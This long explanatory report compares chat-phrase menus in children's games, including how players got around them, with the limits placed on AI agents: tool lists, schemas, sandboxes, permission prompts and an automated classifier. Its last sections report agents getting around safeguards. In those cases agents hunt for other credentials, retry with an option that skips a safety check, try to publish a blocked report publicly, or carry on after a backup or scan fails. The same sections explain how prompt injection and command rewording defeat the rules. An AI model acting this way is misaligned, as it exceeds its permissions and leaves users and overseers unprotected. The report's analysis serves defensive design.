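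Players of Rocket League, a game of football played with cars, also used friendly or neutral preset phrases as insults. The developer's original quick-chat phrases included "Nice Shot!" and "What a Save!", and Psyonix's *We’re Expanding Your Quick Chat Options* (2016) added 27 more, such as "Great Clear!" and "My fault." Gfinity Esports' *Rocket League* lists "What a Save!" and "Great Pass!" among the five most toxic quick chats, and explains that players receive "Great Pass!" when they bungle a clearance and give the other team a goal.

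League of Legends, a team battle game by Riot Games, has wordless signals called "pings", which players place on a location or an item to alert their teammates. The question mark ping means that an enemy has gone missing, but players now also use it to praise a brilliant move, show anger, or ask what on earth a teammate was thinking (Qiao, 2025, *Bystander Interventions in MOBA Games*). Riot announced the removal of another ping, "Bait", less than a year after introducing it. *League of Legends Is Removing an "Unacceptable" Ping Soon* reports that players spammed it over teammates who had made mistakes, and that some had taken the icon for a rope and used it to suggest self-harm.

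Once players expect sarcasm, they doubt sincere messages too. In *Suspecting Sarcasm*, Poeller, Dechant and colleagues showed 959 League of Legends players either ten positive or ten negative chat logs and asked for their reactions. Players tended to dismiss friendly words as sarcastic. Adding more friendly phrases to a menu may therefore do little to improve the mood of a hostile game.

When developers remove one phrase, players switch to another, so developers have increasingly given the target a way to avoid the signal. A Hearthstone player can "squelch" an opponent, which hides the opponent's emotes without telling them. In Riot's case, players had been mocking dead teammates by pinging the timers that count down to their return. Riot Games' *Patch 13.19 Notes* (2023) describes a change that made pings on a teammate's status visible only to the sender, so players could still look up the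 information but could no longer use it to harass anyone. Epic Games' *New “See Confrontational Emotes” Setting in Fortnite* (2024) describes a setting for four taunting gestures. Anyone can still perform them, but by default players see them only from friends in their own party, and a stranger who performs one appears to be standing still.

These measures work better than rewording because the game doesn't have to decide what the sender meant, but they cover only the signals the developer has thought of. Dot Esports' *LoL players find more ways to BM following recent ping changes* describes a professional player who found a new way to taunt after Riot's changes. In children's worlds, players can also use the safety tools to hurt each other. Collier lists Club Penguin players who reported others to get them punished, and who used blocking to shut a child out of a group.

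### Willing and unwilling receivers

A menu protects a child who does not want to join in getting round it. In Toontown, a stranger could not use SpeedChat to send that child a sexual message. If the stranger tried a code that the child did not know, the child saw only someone jumping about and saying hello. The stranger could still be unpleasant, but only by using menu phrases such as "You stink!" or compliments at the wrong moment.

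Two players who both want to get round the menu can do so, and the controls that let a target mute someone don't help because neither player wants to use them. The same is true when a stranger has coaxed a child into cooperating. SpeedChat even supplied some of the phrases for coaxing. The exchange Farmer describes opens with "Please be my friend" and "Come to my house?", and a child who knew the furniture trick from classmates might have thought it was part of the game. The covert channel needed to carry only 31 bits, harmless in themselves, before the stranger could type.

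The protection for unwilling children also fails if a stranger can show them readable text by other means. Roblox filters its chat, but it also hosts Spray Paint!, a game in which players paint the walls of a virtual skate park. OpenCritic's *Roblox Players Use Popular Game to Bypass Chat Filters*, citing CBS News, reports that players have used the walls for hate speech. This is a form of Farmer's Block-Chat with a better writing tool, and it needs no code because any passer-by who can read will understand it. Players could also form letters with Toontown's picture frames, but others had to visit the house to see them.

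Most of the evidence on children consists of anecdotes and of observations by a few adults. It is enough to refute the claim that players could not swap passwords in the game, since that takes only one working method and the fan pages describe two. It does not show how many children used those methods or what happened to them afterwards. People are also more likely to write about clever evasions than about uneventful play. Collier's own 11-year-old, a keen Club Penguin player for a few weeks, had noticed only some cheating and occasional meanness. *A teen on kid virtual worlds* (Collier, 2010) quotes a former player, Julia Tanenbaum, who recalls that there was "occasionally underground activity" despite moderators, filters and word lists, but that most children were there to play games and hang out.

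No study appears to have compared rates of harm in the same children's game with and without a chat menu. Riot came close with older players in 2021, when it turned off typed chat between opposing teams in League of Legends and left them only emotes during a match. According to PC Gamer's *Riot is disabling cross-team chat in League of Legends*, the company planned to judge the change by reports of verbal abuse, penalty rates, surveys and feedback. Reports of verbal abuse would be a poor measure on their own, because they would probably fall once opponents could no longer type to each other, even if the same players switched to insulting each other with emotes.

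## What has limiting chat cost platforms and their users?

Roblox, a platform where users play games made by other users, limited chat on a far larger scale than Riot did and published figures from before and after the change. Disney's menus restricted what players could say, while Roblox lets people type but in effect keeps an allowlist of which pairs of people can talk to each other.

Since early January 2026, Roblox has required users everywhere to pass an age check before using text or voice chat. Most do this by letting software estimate their age from their face. Roblox set out the resulting limits in a reply to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator.

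| Age according to the check | Strangers the user can chat with in a game | Default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9 | Under 13 | Off, but a parent can turn it on |
| 9 to 12 | Under 16 | On, except for one-to-one messages |
| 13 to 15 | 9 to 17 | On |
| 16 to 17 | 13 to 24 | On |
| 18 and over | 16 and over | On |

"Trusted friends" are exempt from the age limits, much as Secret Friends were exempt from Toontown's menu.

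The limits depend on accurate age estimates. In tests by the UK's Age Check Certification Scheme, the estimates for under-18s were wrong by 1.4 years on average. If the software estimates that a 14-year-old is 16, strangers aged up to 24 can talk to them. If it estimates that an 18-year-old is 17, that adult can talk to 13-year-olds. Roblox also concedes that people can use someone else's account or share a device with a sibling. It looks for patterns of play that don't fit the recorded age, and may then ask for another check.

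In June Roblox added account types that limit games as well as chat. Roblox Kids, for ages 5 to 8, has chat off by default and only the mildest games. Roblox Select, for ages 9 to 15, allows chat with trusted friends and users of a similar age. At 16, users get the full library except games for adults. Anyone who has not passed an age check gets a restricted account without chat.

### Users and bookings

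Roblox reports its sales as bookings, which are roughly what users spend in a period, mostly on the platform's virtual currency. The figures below come from its shareholder letters, beginning with the *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Those for the latest quarter come from Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026).

| Quarter | Average daily users | Change on a year earlier | Bookings | Change on a year earlier | Daily users who had passed an age check |
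|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 152 million | +70% | $1.9 billion | +70% | Not yet required |
| October–December 2025 | 144 million | +69% | $2.2 billion | +63% | 45% (end of January) |
| January–March 2026 | 132 million | +35% | $1.7 billion | +43% | 51% |
| April–June 2026 | 123 million | +10% | $1.6 billion | +8% | 57% |
| July–September 2026 | 138 million | −9% | $1.7 billion | −12% | 64% |

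In February 2026, Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* forecast bookings of $8.28 to $8.55 billion for the year. At the end of April, Roblox (2026) cut the forecast by about $950 million, to between $7.33 and $7.60 billion, blaming continuing "safety headwinds". In July it stopped forecasting the full year, but it now expects bookings in the last quarter to fall by 10 to 15 percent, which would bring the 2026 total to about $6.9 billion. That total would be roughly $1.5 billion below the middle of the original forecast and only slightly above the $6.8 billion of 2025.

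### How much of this did the chat limits cause?

The April letter describes how the age check held back growth. Users who had not passed it could not chat, those who had passed it found fewer people to talk to, and new users joined more slowly.

The age check blocks a larger share of conversations than of users, because both players must have passed it to chat. If 51 percent of users have passed and players meet at random, both players have passed in only 26 percent of pairs (0.51²). At 64 percent, the figure is 41 percent. The age limits then rule out some of these pairs. Friends who get checked together will be able to chat more often than these figures imply, and Roblox now groups players by age, which should also help.

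The cost of this is harder to estimate. In February Roblox estimated that the age check was reducing bookings growth by a "low-single-digit" amount, and growth in playing time by somewhat more. One percentage point of bookings growth was worth about $68 million, so a loss of one to three points would be about $70 to $200 million. The April cut was equal to 14 points. The check may well have cost more than Roblox first thought, but the "safety headwinds" also included the new accounts, which limit games. Roblox also has some reason to prefer this explanation to admitting that its most popular games are fading.

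Roblox began losing users before the age check applied worldwide. It lost about eight million daily users between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, when only Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands had the check, and only from late in the fourth quarter.

Russia's ban on Roblox, which lasted from December 2025 to June 2026, explains a small part of the platform's loss of 21 million daily users between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Roblox (2026) estimates in its second-quarter letter that the ban took about three percentage points off annual growth in daily users, which is between three and four million people. Annual growth also slowed in the United States and Canada, where a Russian ban should have made little difference, from 32 percent at the end of 2025 to 6 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

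The comparison with 2025 matters more, because Roblox had several enormous hits that year, including *Grow a Garden* and *Steal a Brainrot*, which 25 million people once played at the same time. Some decline from that peak was likely with or without an age check. Daily users fell year on year for the first time in Roblox's history in the third quarter of 2026 (TSOH Investment Research, *Roblox*, 2026), but they had grown by 70 percent in the same quarter of 2025.

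By July Roblox was giving other reasons for its weak bookings. Young players in the United States and Canada had moved to games where they spent less per hour, and it had changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players for longer. Limits on chat could have contributed, since a player has less reason to buy a costume if nobody can comment on it, but Roblox does not mention this in the letter.

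Daily users then rose from 123 million to 138 million in the third quarter, even though the chat rule was still in force (Takahashi, 2026, *Roblox grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*). Roblox had expected a rise because of the season and its new recommendations, and Russian players had also returned. The rule evidently does not prevent growth, since daily users in India and Japan rose by about a third over the year.

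The chat limits probably did reduce playing and spending, but the $950 million cut is a poor measure of by how much. Roblox could make a better estimate from its own records by comparing playing time in the three countries that had the age check weeks before the rest with playing time in similar countries over the same weeks. In its February letter, Roblox reported that about 60 percent of daily users in those three countries had passed the check, but not how playing time there changed.

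Leaving chat open would also have had costs. In the first half of 2026, Roblox set aside $91 million for legal settlements and negotiations with US states over consumer protection and the safety of young users.

### Making the limits cheaper

Roblox has tried to restore some of the lost conversation while keeping the age check. In one method, a language model rewords some messages in real time that a filter would otherwise block, so "hurry the hell up" might arrive as "hurry up". According to Roblox's reply to Ofcom, the system rephrases profanity, while filters block personal information.

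Rewriting messages instead of blocking them makes a filter's mistakes less disruptive. If a filter blocks a harmless message, the conversation stops, but if a model needlessly rewords it, the other player still gets most of the meaning. The sender loses some control, because a model that misreads a joke may send something the child did not mean. Rewriting also does little to stop an adult who is trying to win a child's trust, since such an adult has good reason to be polite. Roblox reports a "meaningful improvement in relevant safety metrics" since it introduced the system, but gives no figures.

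Roblox has also returned to menu chat. In April it promised preset messages that all users could send, and in July it launched Quick Words, which seems to be the same feature. Players were soon sending more than five million of these messages a day, a small number compared with the billions of daily chat messages Roblox had described in February. According to Roblox, communication on the platform in July was still below its level before the age check.

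### What the limits left open

The age check applied to chat, but adults had other ways to approach children. In September 2025 Roblox made nine commitments to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety's *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming* lists some of them, including private accounts by default for under-16s and tools to stop adults from contacting them without a parent's consent.

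The regulator tested the platform in 2026 and found that adult strangers could still send children connection requests, as Ars Technica's *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids* (2026) reports. Anyone on Roblox could also see children's account names, interests and the names of their connections. A connection request is a message even without text, because the child learns from it that this person wants to know them. An adult who finds the child on another service can then use details from the profile to start a conversation.

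On 20 August 2026 eSafety accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Roblox. The undertaking gave Roblox three months to restrict contact between adults and children, make children's accounts private by default and submit its controls, including the age estimates, to an outside audit, according to Bitdefender (2026). If Roblox breaks the undertaking, the regulator can go to Australia's Federal Court. Roblox says it was already complying with the law.

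The tests show that adults could get in, but not how many did or whether the chat rule has reduced harm. Ofcom asked Roblox for an assessment of the results, and Roblox replied that it was still working on one because the feature was so new. By then, shareholders had received an estimate of what the age check cost.

Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reports that Roblox can detect up to 98 percent of attempts to share personal information in English but still has no effective tools for Arabic. Roblox has therefore turned off chat for users of all ages in the United Arab Emirates. A phrase menu would avoid much of this problem because a translator would need to check it only once.

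### Conversations that move elsewhere

Players who cannot talk on one service can talk on another. Roblox believes that friends use outside communication tools during much of their time playing together, and these tools may not meet its safety standards. The company gives no figures, and it has an interest in making this claim because it is building its own voice and video calls. It also does not say whether outside chat grew after January. Some growth seems likely because communication on the platform fell while existing users kept coming back at the usual rate, but some of them may have talked less.

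A stranger who wants to move a child to another service, where Roblox's filters and age limits don't apply, only has to get one short piece of information through, such as a username. If a filter caught 98 percent of such attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 35 times would have about an even chance of getting one through. The age limits protect better here, because they stop an adult from sending the first message if the software has judged the adult's age correctly.

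Whether a chat limit reduces harm overall depends on how many conversations move to other services and how dangerous those services are. If a platform blocks 100 risky conversations, but ten of them move to a service where harm is ten times as likely, children are no safer overall.

The BBC found racist and sexual messages on Club Penguin Online, a fan-run copy of Disney's Club Penguin, which gives an idea of how much worse the places children move to can be. Disney had closed the official game in 2017, so fans who wanted to keep playing had to use a copy, and their move is not evidence that strict chat rules drive children away. A game that looks familiar can also mislead parents, who may remember the original's safety rules and assume that the copy has them too.

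### What children lose

Children use chat to ask for help, usually with opening a door or beating a monster, and preset phrases can cover many of these questions. A menu is much less useful to a child who is being bullied or is afraid to go home, unless its designer included a suitable phrase. If chat is off, the child cannot tell other players anything. A report button may help with abuse inside the game, but the child has to realise that something is wrong and that the button is meant for it.

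Menu-only chat also deprives staff of information, because children can't type messages suggesting abuse or self-harm that a moderator or a program might notice. A company's count of daily users or bookings would not show this loss.

Chat limits also burden some children more than others. On Roblox, a child under nine can chat only if a parent turns chat on. Roblox also reports that fewer users have passed the age check in countries where the law requires a parent's consent for the face scan. Children whose parents are absent or hostile may most need someone else to talk to, and they are probably the least likely to get a parent's permission.

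A menu could include a phrase such as "I need to talk to a grown-up" that goes only to trained staff. This would not weaken the menu's protection against strangers, but the company would have to pay people to answer.

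## How are AI agents' actions limited in products, and where do the limits fail?

The makers of AI agents restrict software much as chat menus restrict people, and in a few products the list of permitted actions is about as short as a child's chat menu. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health, a New York company, issues first prescriptions for acne without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

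Patients using a Utah medical company's acne app confirm their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, 2026).

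The list rules out some mistakes. If the software that sends orders to the pharmacy checks each one against the list, no answer or photograph can get a patient an opioid, and a patient who lies in the questionnaire can get only an acne cream. But a listed treatment can still be wrong for a particular patient, for instance if the app mistakes another skin disease for acne or overlooks an allergy.

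Utah relies on doctors to find such errors, and their oversight decreases over three stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review each prescription and must approve it before the patient receives it. The app then issues prescriptions directly for up to 500 patients, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the last stage, a doctor checks a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. Before moving to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events.

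These numbers are too small to prove much about rare harms. If 100 patients have no serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 500 patients have none, the limit is about 0.6 percent. Acne creams are probably much safer than that, judging by the choice of drugs on the list, but the trial can't show it. The monthly sample will miss nine out of ten isolated mistakes that cause no noticeable side effect. But if the same mistake affects 20 patients, the sample has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them.

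The company also can't add to the list on its own. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) exempts the company from certain rules for 12 months, but only for the services in its approved proposal. Any amendment needs the signatures of the company and both state bodies involved, whereas the developer of an ordinary AI agent can add a tool by editing a file.

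A list can limit the kind of decision an AI makes as well as its choice of drug. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the start-up Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs but may not start a patient on any of them, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The list excludes painkillers, injectable drugs and ADHD drugs. It is long, but the AI only renews drugs that a human doctor has already judged suitable for the patient.

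A programming agent could do little if it were restricted to lists like these. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex edit a programmer's files, run programs and fetch material from the web, and nobody can list every command a project will need in advance. Their makers therefore combine several looser limits, which three parties may get around. A user may want the agent to do more, or to stop asking for permission. An outsider may plant text in something the agent reads. The agent itself may look for another route after a refusal or an error, even if nobody told it to.

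### Tool lists

The simplest limit is an allowlist of tools. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a description and a list of arguments, and the software around the model passes these to the model along with the task. When the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool only if its name is on the list.

According to Anthropic's documentation, the software, not the prompt or the model, enforces Claude Code's permission rules. If a user denies a whole tool, Claude Code also removes the tool's description from the model's input.

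Users of Claude Code can sort tools and commands into an "allow" list of those that may run, an "ask" list of those that need confirmation and a "deny" list of those that may not run. The software checks "deny" first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match. The software company Docker uses the same three lists in its own system for building agents, but checks "allow" before "ask". If a user allows all commands of git, a program that tracks changes to code, but puts "git push", which sends code to a shared server, on the "ask" list, Claude Code asks before each push, while Docker's agent pushes without asking. A user who copied the lists from Claude Code to Docker's system could lose the safeguard without noticing.

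A tool list prevents an agent from using unlisted tools, but a listed tool may be able to do much more than its name suggests. The most important example is the shell, the program where programmers type commands to the operating system. Through this single entry, an agent can start almost any other program on the computer. SpeedChat would have had the same weakness if one of its menu entries had let players type anything.

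Claude Code can limit the shell to particular commands, but some commands run other commands. A rule that allows the Python interpreter allows any Python program, including one that deletes files. A tool that sets up a programming environment may run whatever command follows its name. A program for finding files can have an option to delete what it finds. Claude Code asks before such a deletion even if the user has allowed the search program, but its developers had to know about the option to add this exception. Anthropic admits in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that its list of rules that effectively allow everything is bound to be incomplete.

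Many users write rules that allow almost any command because it is convenient. In June 2026, 43 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that let an interpreter run anything, and another 5 percent allowed every shell command outright, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

An agent may also have two tools that can reach the same data. According to the University of Vermont's guidance, Claude Code can reach a file through its built-in reading and editing tools or through the shell, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. A university that wants to keep an agent away from student records has to block both paths.

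### Structured actions

Developers can also limit how the model fills in a tool call by writing a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool's arguments and the values each can take. The schema for a payment tool might require a recipient, who must be Alice, Bilal or Carla, and a whole number of dollars from 1 to 50. The software can reject a finished call that doesn't fit the schema. It can also use a method called constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing an invalid call.

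A language model produces text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token. For constrained decoding, the software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules about what may come next. Before each pick, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid call, sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so they add up to one. After each pick, it updates its place in the grammar and repeats the process until the call is complete.

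If each digit is a separate token, the grammar for the amount works as follows.

| Digits written so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| None | Any digit from 1 to 9 |
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | Any digit, or the end of the number |
| 5 | 0, or the end of the number |
| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | The end of the number |
| Two digits | The end of the number |

The model can't write 51, because after a 5 the software leaves only 0 and the end of the number to choose from.

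Now suppose the model has reached the recipient's name and gives "Eve" a probability of 60 percent, "Alice" 20 percent, "Bilal" 10 percent and tokens that don't fit the other 10 percent. The software rules out "Eve" and the tokens that don't fit, then scales "Alice" up to 67 percent and "Bilal" to 33 percent. Eve can't receive money, but Alice or Bilal will get a payment that nobody intended, because the form has no option for paying no one. A careful designer would add "none of these" to the list of recipients and have the software cancel the payment if the model chooses it.

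Constrained decoding ensures that a completed call has the right form, but the call can still do harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant asked to email today's schedule to the user's boss. They note that hostile text in the calendar could change the body of the email even if the tools, their order and the boss's address are all fixed. The boss might receive an insult or a false resignation in the user's name. The schema can't prevent this because the body is free text.

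Arguments with only a few possible values can do harm too. A payment of $50 to Alice fits the schema whether or not the user owes Alice money. Twenty such payments come to $1,000, so a limit on each call does not limit the total unless the software also tracks it.

### Rules about arguments

A developer can add rules about which argument values are acceptable. In one of Docker's examples, the "ask" list contains the entry "shell:cmd=git push*". Here "shell" is the tool, "cmd" is the argument that holds the command, and the star stands for any text. The software asks for confirmation before it runs a shell command that begins with "git push", unless another rule has already allowed it. Docker's other examples block commands that request administrator rights and require confirmation before the agent writes to a folder of important files.

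Rules that check a tool call's arguments are reliable when the software can compare values exactly, as it can with an account number. Claude Code lets users deny a call or require confirmation based on the value of a single argument, but it doesn't let them allow a call on that basis. One acceptable value doesn't make the call safe, since a payment to the right person may still be for the wrong amount. An omitted argument never matches such a rule, so a rule against a dangerous value doesn't stop a call that omits the argument if the tool uses that value by default.

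Shell commands are harder to check because the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic's documentation says that patterns that try to limit a command's arguments are "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The rule fails to recognise a GitHub download if the command lists its options in a different order, stores the address in a variable or reaches the site through a redirect.

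If an "allow" rule fails to recognise a harmless command, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if a "deny" rule fails to recognise a harmful one, the command passes to the remaining rules and may run. Anthropic warns that a "deny" rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Word blocklists in children's games failed in the same way when players spelled an insult differently or spread it over several messages.

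Claude Code reduces the problem by checking each command in a line separately. Every command needs permission, and one forbidden command blocks the whole line. If the software can't fully analyse a command, it asks the user, and it always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. This approach follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default.

Patterns also can't establish whether the user wanted a particular call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent has to search for the report, so it takes the file's name from text the user didn't write. The same search result might contain a request to email a copy to a stranger. Both emails use the same tool and have the same form, and a rule against using anything from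 the search result would also block the email to Alice.

The research system SARA lets outside text supply details that the task needs, but not add recipients or actions. One part of SARA, which works separately from the agent, checks each tool's output for text that suggests an action. After it finds any, SARA reviews every later call that would have an outside effect. The user's request or the results of earlier authorised calls must support the call's purpose, its place in the sequence of steps and its arguments. A stranger's address does not become authorised by appearing again later in the agent's history. On two collections of simulated tasks, attacks succeeded at most 0.63 percent of the time in the four main settings. SARA cannot guarantee that attacks will fail, because it can misinterpret what the user meant.

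A check is more reliable if it examines the action itself instead of the command's wording. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy, a program that sits between Claude Code and GitHub when the agent runs on Anthropic's servers. The proxy receives the same request however the agent phrases its command. The agent has only a limited credential, which GitHub would not accept. The proxy checks the requested action, for instance that the agent is pushing code only to the branch the user chose, and then adds the real access token.

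### Sandboxes and lists of websites

A sandbox extends this approach to everything a program does with files and the network. The operating system blocks access to anything outside the sandbox, whatever command the agent uses. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that users set these boundaries in advance, so the agent can work inside them without asking about each command.

Teaching slides from UT Austin compare what the agent can touch and when it must ask for permission in Codex and Claude Code. Codex has a separate setting for each, "sandbox_mode" and "approval_policy". Claude Code uses its sandbox for the first and its permission rules for the second, although those rules also affect what its tools can touch. According to the slides, a sandbox's limits hold "even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing". If a sandbox confines an agent's shell to one project folder, an agent that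 misunderstands an instruction can ruin that project but not files outside the folder. This assumes that the sandbox has no flaws and that the agent has no other tool that works outside it.

Programming agents usually need some access to the internet, so developers combine the sandbox with an allowlist of website domains, such as github.com. All traffic passes through a proxy that refuses connections to other domains. Docker's *Policies* describes two starting points. The "Locked Down" setting permits no domain until the user adds it. The "Balanced" setting already permits AI providers, code-hosting sites and sites where programmers download software components.

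Lists of permitted sites fail when a site on the list accepts data from anyone. An agent may need github.com to download code, but anyone can open an account there, including an attacker. If the agent can also upload, a hijacked agent can send private files to the attacker's account. The proxy that enforces the list checks only the site's name, so it can't distinguish this upload from normal use. Docker and Anthropic both give github.com as an example of a domain that may let data out.

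Broad permissions are hard to avoid. Docker warns users on its policy page about allowing broad domains like github.com, but its sample command on the same page for letting agents install software includes github.com. A programming agent that could not reach GitHub would be safer but would fail at many ordinary tasks.

Like the Roman blocks in HercWorld, a public website can carry messages to anyone who can see it. Removing the agent's permission to upload helps but doesn't close every channel. Even a request to read a page contains an address that the agent composes, and that address can carry information to whoever runs the site.

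Anthropic advises developers to prevent an agent with broad credentials for a permitted domain from using them to send data out. It also warns of domain fronting, which disguises a connection to a forbidden site as a connection to a permitted one. For stronger protection, it recommends a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. Such a proxy could also check which account receives an upload, but it would handle passwords and private files in readable form, so developers would have to protect it especially well.

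Sandboxes also take work to maintain. In its article on auto mode, Anthropic writes that each new capability needs configuring and that anything that needs access to the network or host computer breaks the isolation. When Claude Code's sandbox blocks a website, the user can refuse access, allow it once or add the site to the allowlist permanently. The list therefore tends to grow while the user is working on something else.

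### Permission prompts

A permission prompt shows the user the next tool call and waits for an answer. Users who read and understand the command and know what the task requires can stop harmful calls that no rule covers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such confirmation effective in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions.

Users of Claude Code approve nearly all of its requests for permission. Anthropic once reported that they accepted 93 percent, and in August 2026 it reported 97 percent. But when Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected it 39 percent of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

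Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so an approval rate of 97 percent does not prove that users are careless. To measure how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

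The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so programmers with a live database to protect may be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing the prompts. But neither objection explains why people caught fewer commands later in a session, which is what one would expect if approving had become a habit.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Auto mode uses a classifier based on a language model to decide whether to allow tool calls that simpler rules haven't settled. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't argue for a bad call and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. Auto mode also ignores broad rules that allow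 interpreters, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two steps. A fast filter, tuned to block too much rather than too little, checks every call the classifier receives. If the filter flags a call, the model reasons about it at greater length and makes the final decision. In a test on 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless calls, but the second step reduced this to 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the second step also raised the share that the classifier missed from 6.6 to 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

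In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. Testers had approved 800 of the blocked commands. They stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, and the remaining 110, about one in ten, got past both. Auto mode is clearly an improvement for a user who has stopped reading the prompts. Anthropic concedes it may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

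Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on both products. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. With permission checks off, the rates were 0.09 percent on average for the Claude models and 19.03 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the Claude models resisted almost every attack even without the checks, the test shows little about how well auto mode stops injections. Auto-review seems to have prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

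Routine approval could also distort the results of the Utah pilot. One of the conditions for loosening oversight is that doctors agree with the app 95 percent of the time. Doctors who approved as often as Claude Code's users, who accept 97 percent of prompts, would meet that condition even if they read nothing. Two doctors who independently review 100 prescriptions over at least four weeks have much less reason to hurry than those users. The state could still test the doctors' attention by including a few wrong prescriptions, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, provided that none could reach a patient.

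### Users, outsiders and the agent itself

Users often have every right to loosen a limit. On a programmer's own computer, the limits mostly protect the programmer, who can decide how much protection is worth the interruptions. In a company, they may also protect customers and colleagues, so Claude Code lets administrators disable the mode that runs without prompts, in settings that employees can't override. Strict settings can backfire if employees find the interruptions unbearable. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

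An outsider who plants text for an agent to read can't add a tool to the agent's list, but may get the agent to misuse the permissions it already has. Computer scientists call a program in this position a "confused deputy". The possible damage depends on permissions that the user granted for other reasons, perhaps weeks earlier. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the software normally saves the rule for all future sessions in that project. A rule the user accepted while the agent was reading a colleague's code still applies when the agent later reads a stranger's web page.

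Outsiders can sometimes misdirect an agent without planting any text. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, consider an agent that has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. An attacker who shares the scanning service with the agent's owner could use up the service's quota, so that the scan fails. The agent may then look for another way to finish the task and upload the report unscanned. A filter for malicious instructions would miss this attack because the attacker gives the agent no instructions.

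To see how often this happens, Ma and colleagues ran seven language models on tasks that involved changing files, uploading them or querying databases. In some runs, they made a protective step fail, such as a backup, a scan or a check of access rights. In 41 of the 249 such runs that ended normally (16 percent), the agent continued without the required protection. When failures occurred at random, it did so in 9 of 247 runs (4 percent). In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed its task, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong. In 68 runs of a further experiment, the agent planned to continue without a protection even after receiving a genuine report that it was missing.

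These agents were responding to errors rather than refusals, but Anthropic has seen similar behaviour around access limits and safety checks. In Anthropic's internal records, one agent could not log in to a service and began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other credentials, which may have been meant for a different task. Another agent failed a safety check before releasing software and retried with an option that skipped the check. In a case that auto mode stopped, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness, where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve.

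When auto mode refuses a call, the agent receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limits an agent's attempts, but a few may be enough. If the classifier had an independent 17 percent chance of missing each harmful call, an agent that tried three versions would have a 43 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

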